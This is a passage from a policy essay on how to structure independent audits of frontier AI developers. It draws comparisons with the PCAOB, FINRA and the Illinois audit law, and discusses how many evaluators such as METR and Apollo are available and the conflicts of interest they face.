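The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator, appoints the PCAOB's five members, so a new administration can replace them. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) reports that the Trump administration gave the board new leadership in February.

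The PCAOB also concentrates power in one person, since its chair serves as its chief executive. Christina Ho, a former member, argues that this makes it harder for the other members to check the chair, according to Thomson Reuters' *Former PCAOB Board Member Calls for Sweeping Reforms to Audit Regulator*. The Cato Institute's *Reforming PCAOB* adds that only the chair can call a board meeting. An AI overseer could avoid both problems by separating the two jobs and letting any two members call a meeting.

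Ho also complained that only two of the PCAOB's five members were certified public accountants. The law that created the board fixes the number at two, which keeps accountants from controlling their own overseer. An AI board would find it harder to balance expertise and independence, since most people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer or an evaluator.

Brundage and colleagues propose filling a significant share of the board seats from outside both industries, drawing money from several sources, and letting several governments appoint and remove members. Shared appointments would make it harder for one president to take over the board. The US government seems unlikely to agree, though, given that it held up Britain's tests of American models.

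The authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would instead follow FINRA's model, in which the industry pays for its own regulator. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares this to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the companies they rated. To address this conflict of interest, FINRA has more public governors than industry ones. The objection is that public members can acquire new conflicts of interest and the board can gradually move away from public priorities, a process called "composition drift".

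A proposal in Lawfare would let developers elect the industry members of such a board. All members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. This would protect them from a hostile president, but if the industry captured the board, nobody outside it could remove the members. A court could be given that power on narrow grounds, such as an undisclosed conflict of interest.

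None of this changes who hires the auditor. Duflo and colleagues argue that repeat checks alone are a weak incentive, because auditors who want to be rehired still benefit from a reputation for leniency. If the company doesn't choose its auditor but nobody checks the work, the auditor could take the fixed fee and do very little. The Gujarat evidence supports combining independent selection with repeat checks. For Illinois, that would mean letting the state choose the auditor and paying a second team to repeat part of the work.

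### Are there enough auditors?

The Illinois law "describes a profession that does not exist", according to the summary of Bramwell's (2026) column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* The law requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but nobody has yet agreed on detailed criteria for frontier AI. It also doesn't specify an AI Assurance Level, so a few days of reading documents and months of work inside a company might both count as an audit.

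There is no official list of qualified organisations. The AI Evaluator Forum had eight founding members in December 2025, including METR, Transluce, SecureBio and RAND, but not all of them assess companies. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety assessments. They estimated that METR had 21 to 50 people and Apollo had 15 to 20. They thought these organisations, together with experts they could recruit, could probably cover the industry at the lower assurance levels, but not at the highest.

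A rough calculation supports this. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic took about two and a half people eleven weeks, or roughly half a person-year. If a full Illinois audit took ten times as much work and the law covered eight developers, the audits would need about 40 people working all year. The field could find that many people, but the number might equal most of METR's staff.

Accounting firms could supply more people. They know how to check internal controls and could hire evaluators for the technical parts. They also have thousands of clients, so they could afford to lose one AI company. A specialist with four equal clients would get 25% of its income from each, whereas other professions often treat 10% or 15% as a threat to independence. But large accounting firms also sell consulting. Koivula and Tlaie recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions advising Enron while it audited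 the company's accounts, and the phrase "financial interest" in the Illinois law may not be clear enough to rule out a similar arrangement.

Legal risk may deter some auditors. A developer whose share price fell after an unfavourable report could sue, and a small non-profit might not survive the lawsuit even if it won. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting auditors who act in good faith and follow recognised practices, as long as someone remains liable if a poor audit contributes to harm.

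#### Would METR do it?

The Illinois law allows a developer to pay its auditor but doesn't require it to. METR could therefore carry out an audit with donors' money and keep its rule against company funding. Donors might reasonably ask why they should pay for an audit that the law requires OpenAI or Google to have.

METR may not want the work either. Evaluators now choose projects partly by how much they expect to learn, and METR would soon learn little from checking every year that a company has followed its own procedures. It could also end up auditing safety policies it had helped to write, which the law doesn't forbid.

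The other specialists have difficulties too. AVERI doesn't plan to do most audits itself. Apollo charges for evaluations and would probably be willing to do audits, but sales of its monitoring software could create a conflict of interest. Transluce would have to disclose any conflicts among its audit staff, but the law doesn't clearly treat donations it receives from developers' employees as a financial interest in the developer.

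A public levy might suit METR better than donations or company fees, and METR already accepts some public money. If Illinois collected the fees, chose the auditor and paid it directly, METR could do an occasional audit, or repeat part of someone else's, without depending on the goodwill of the company it was assessing.
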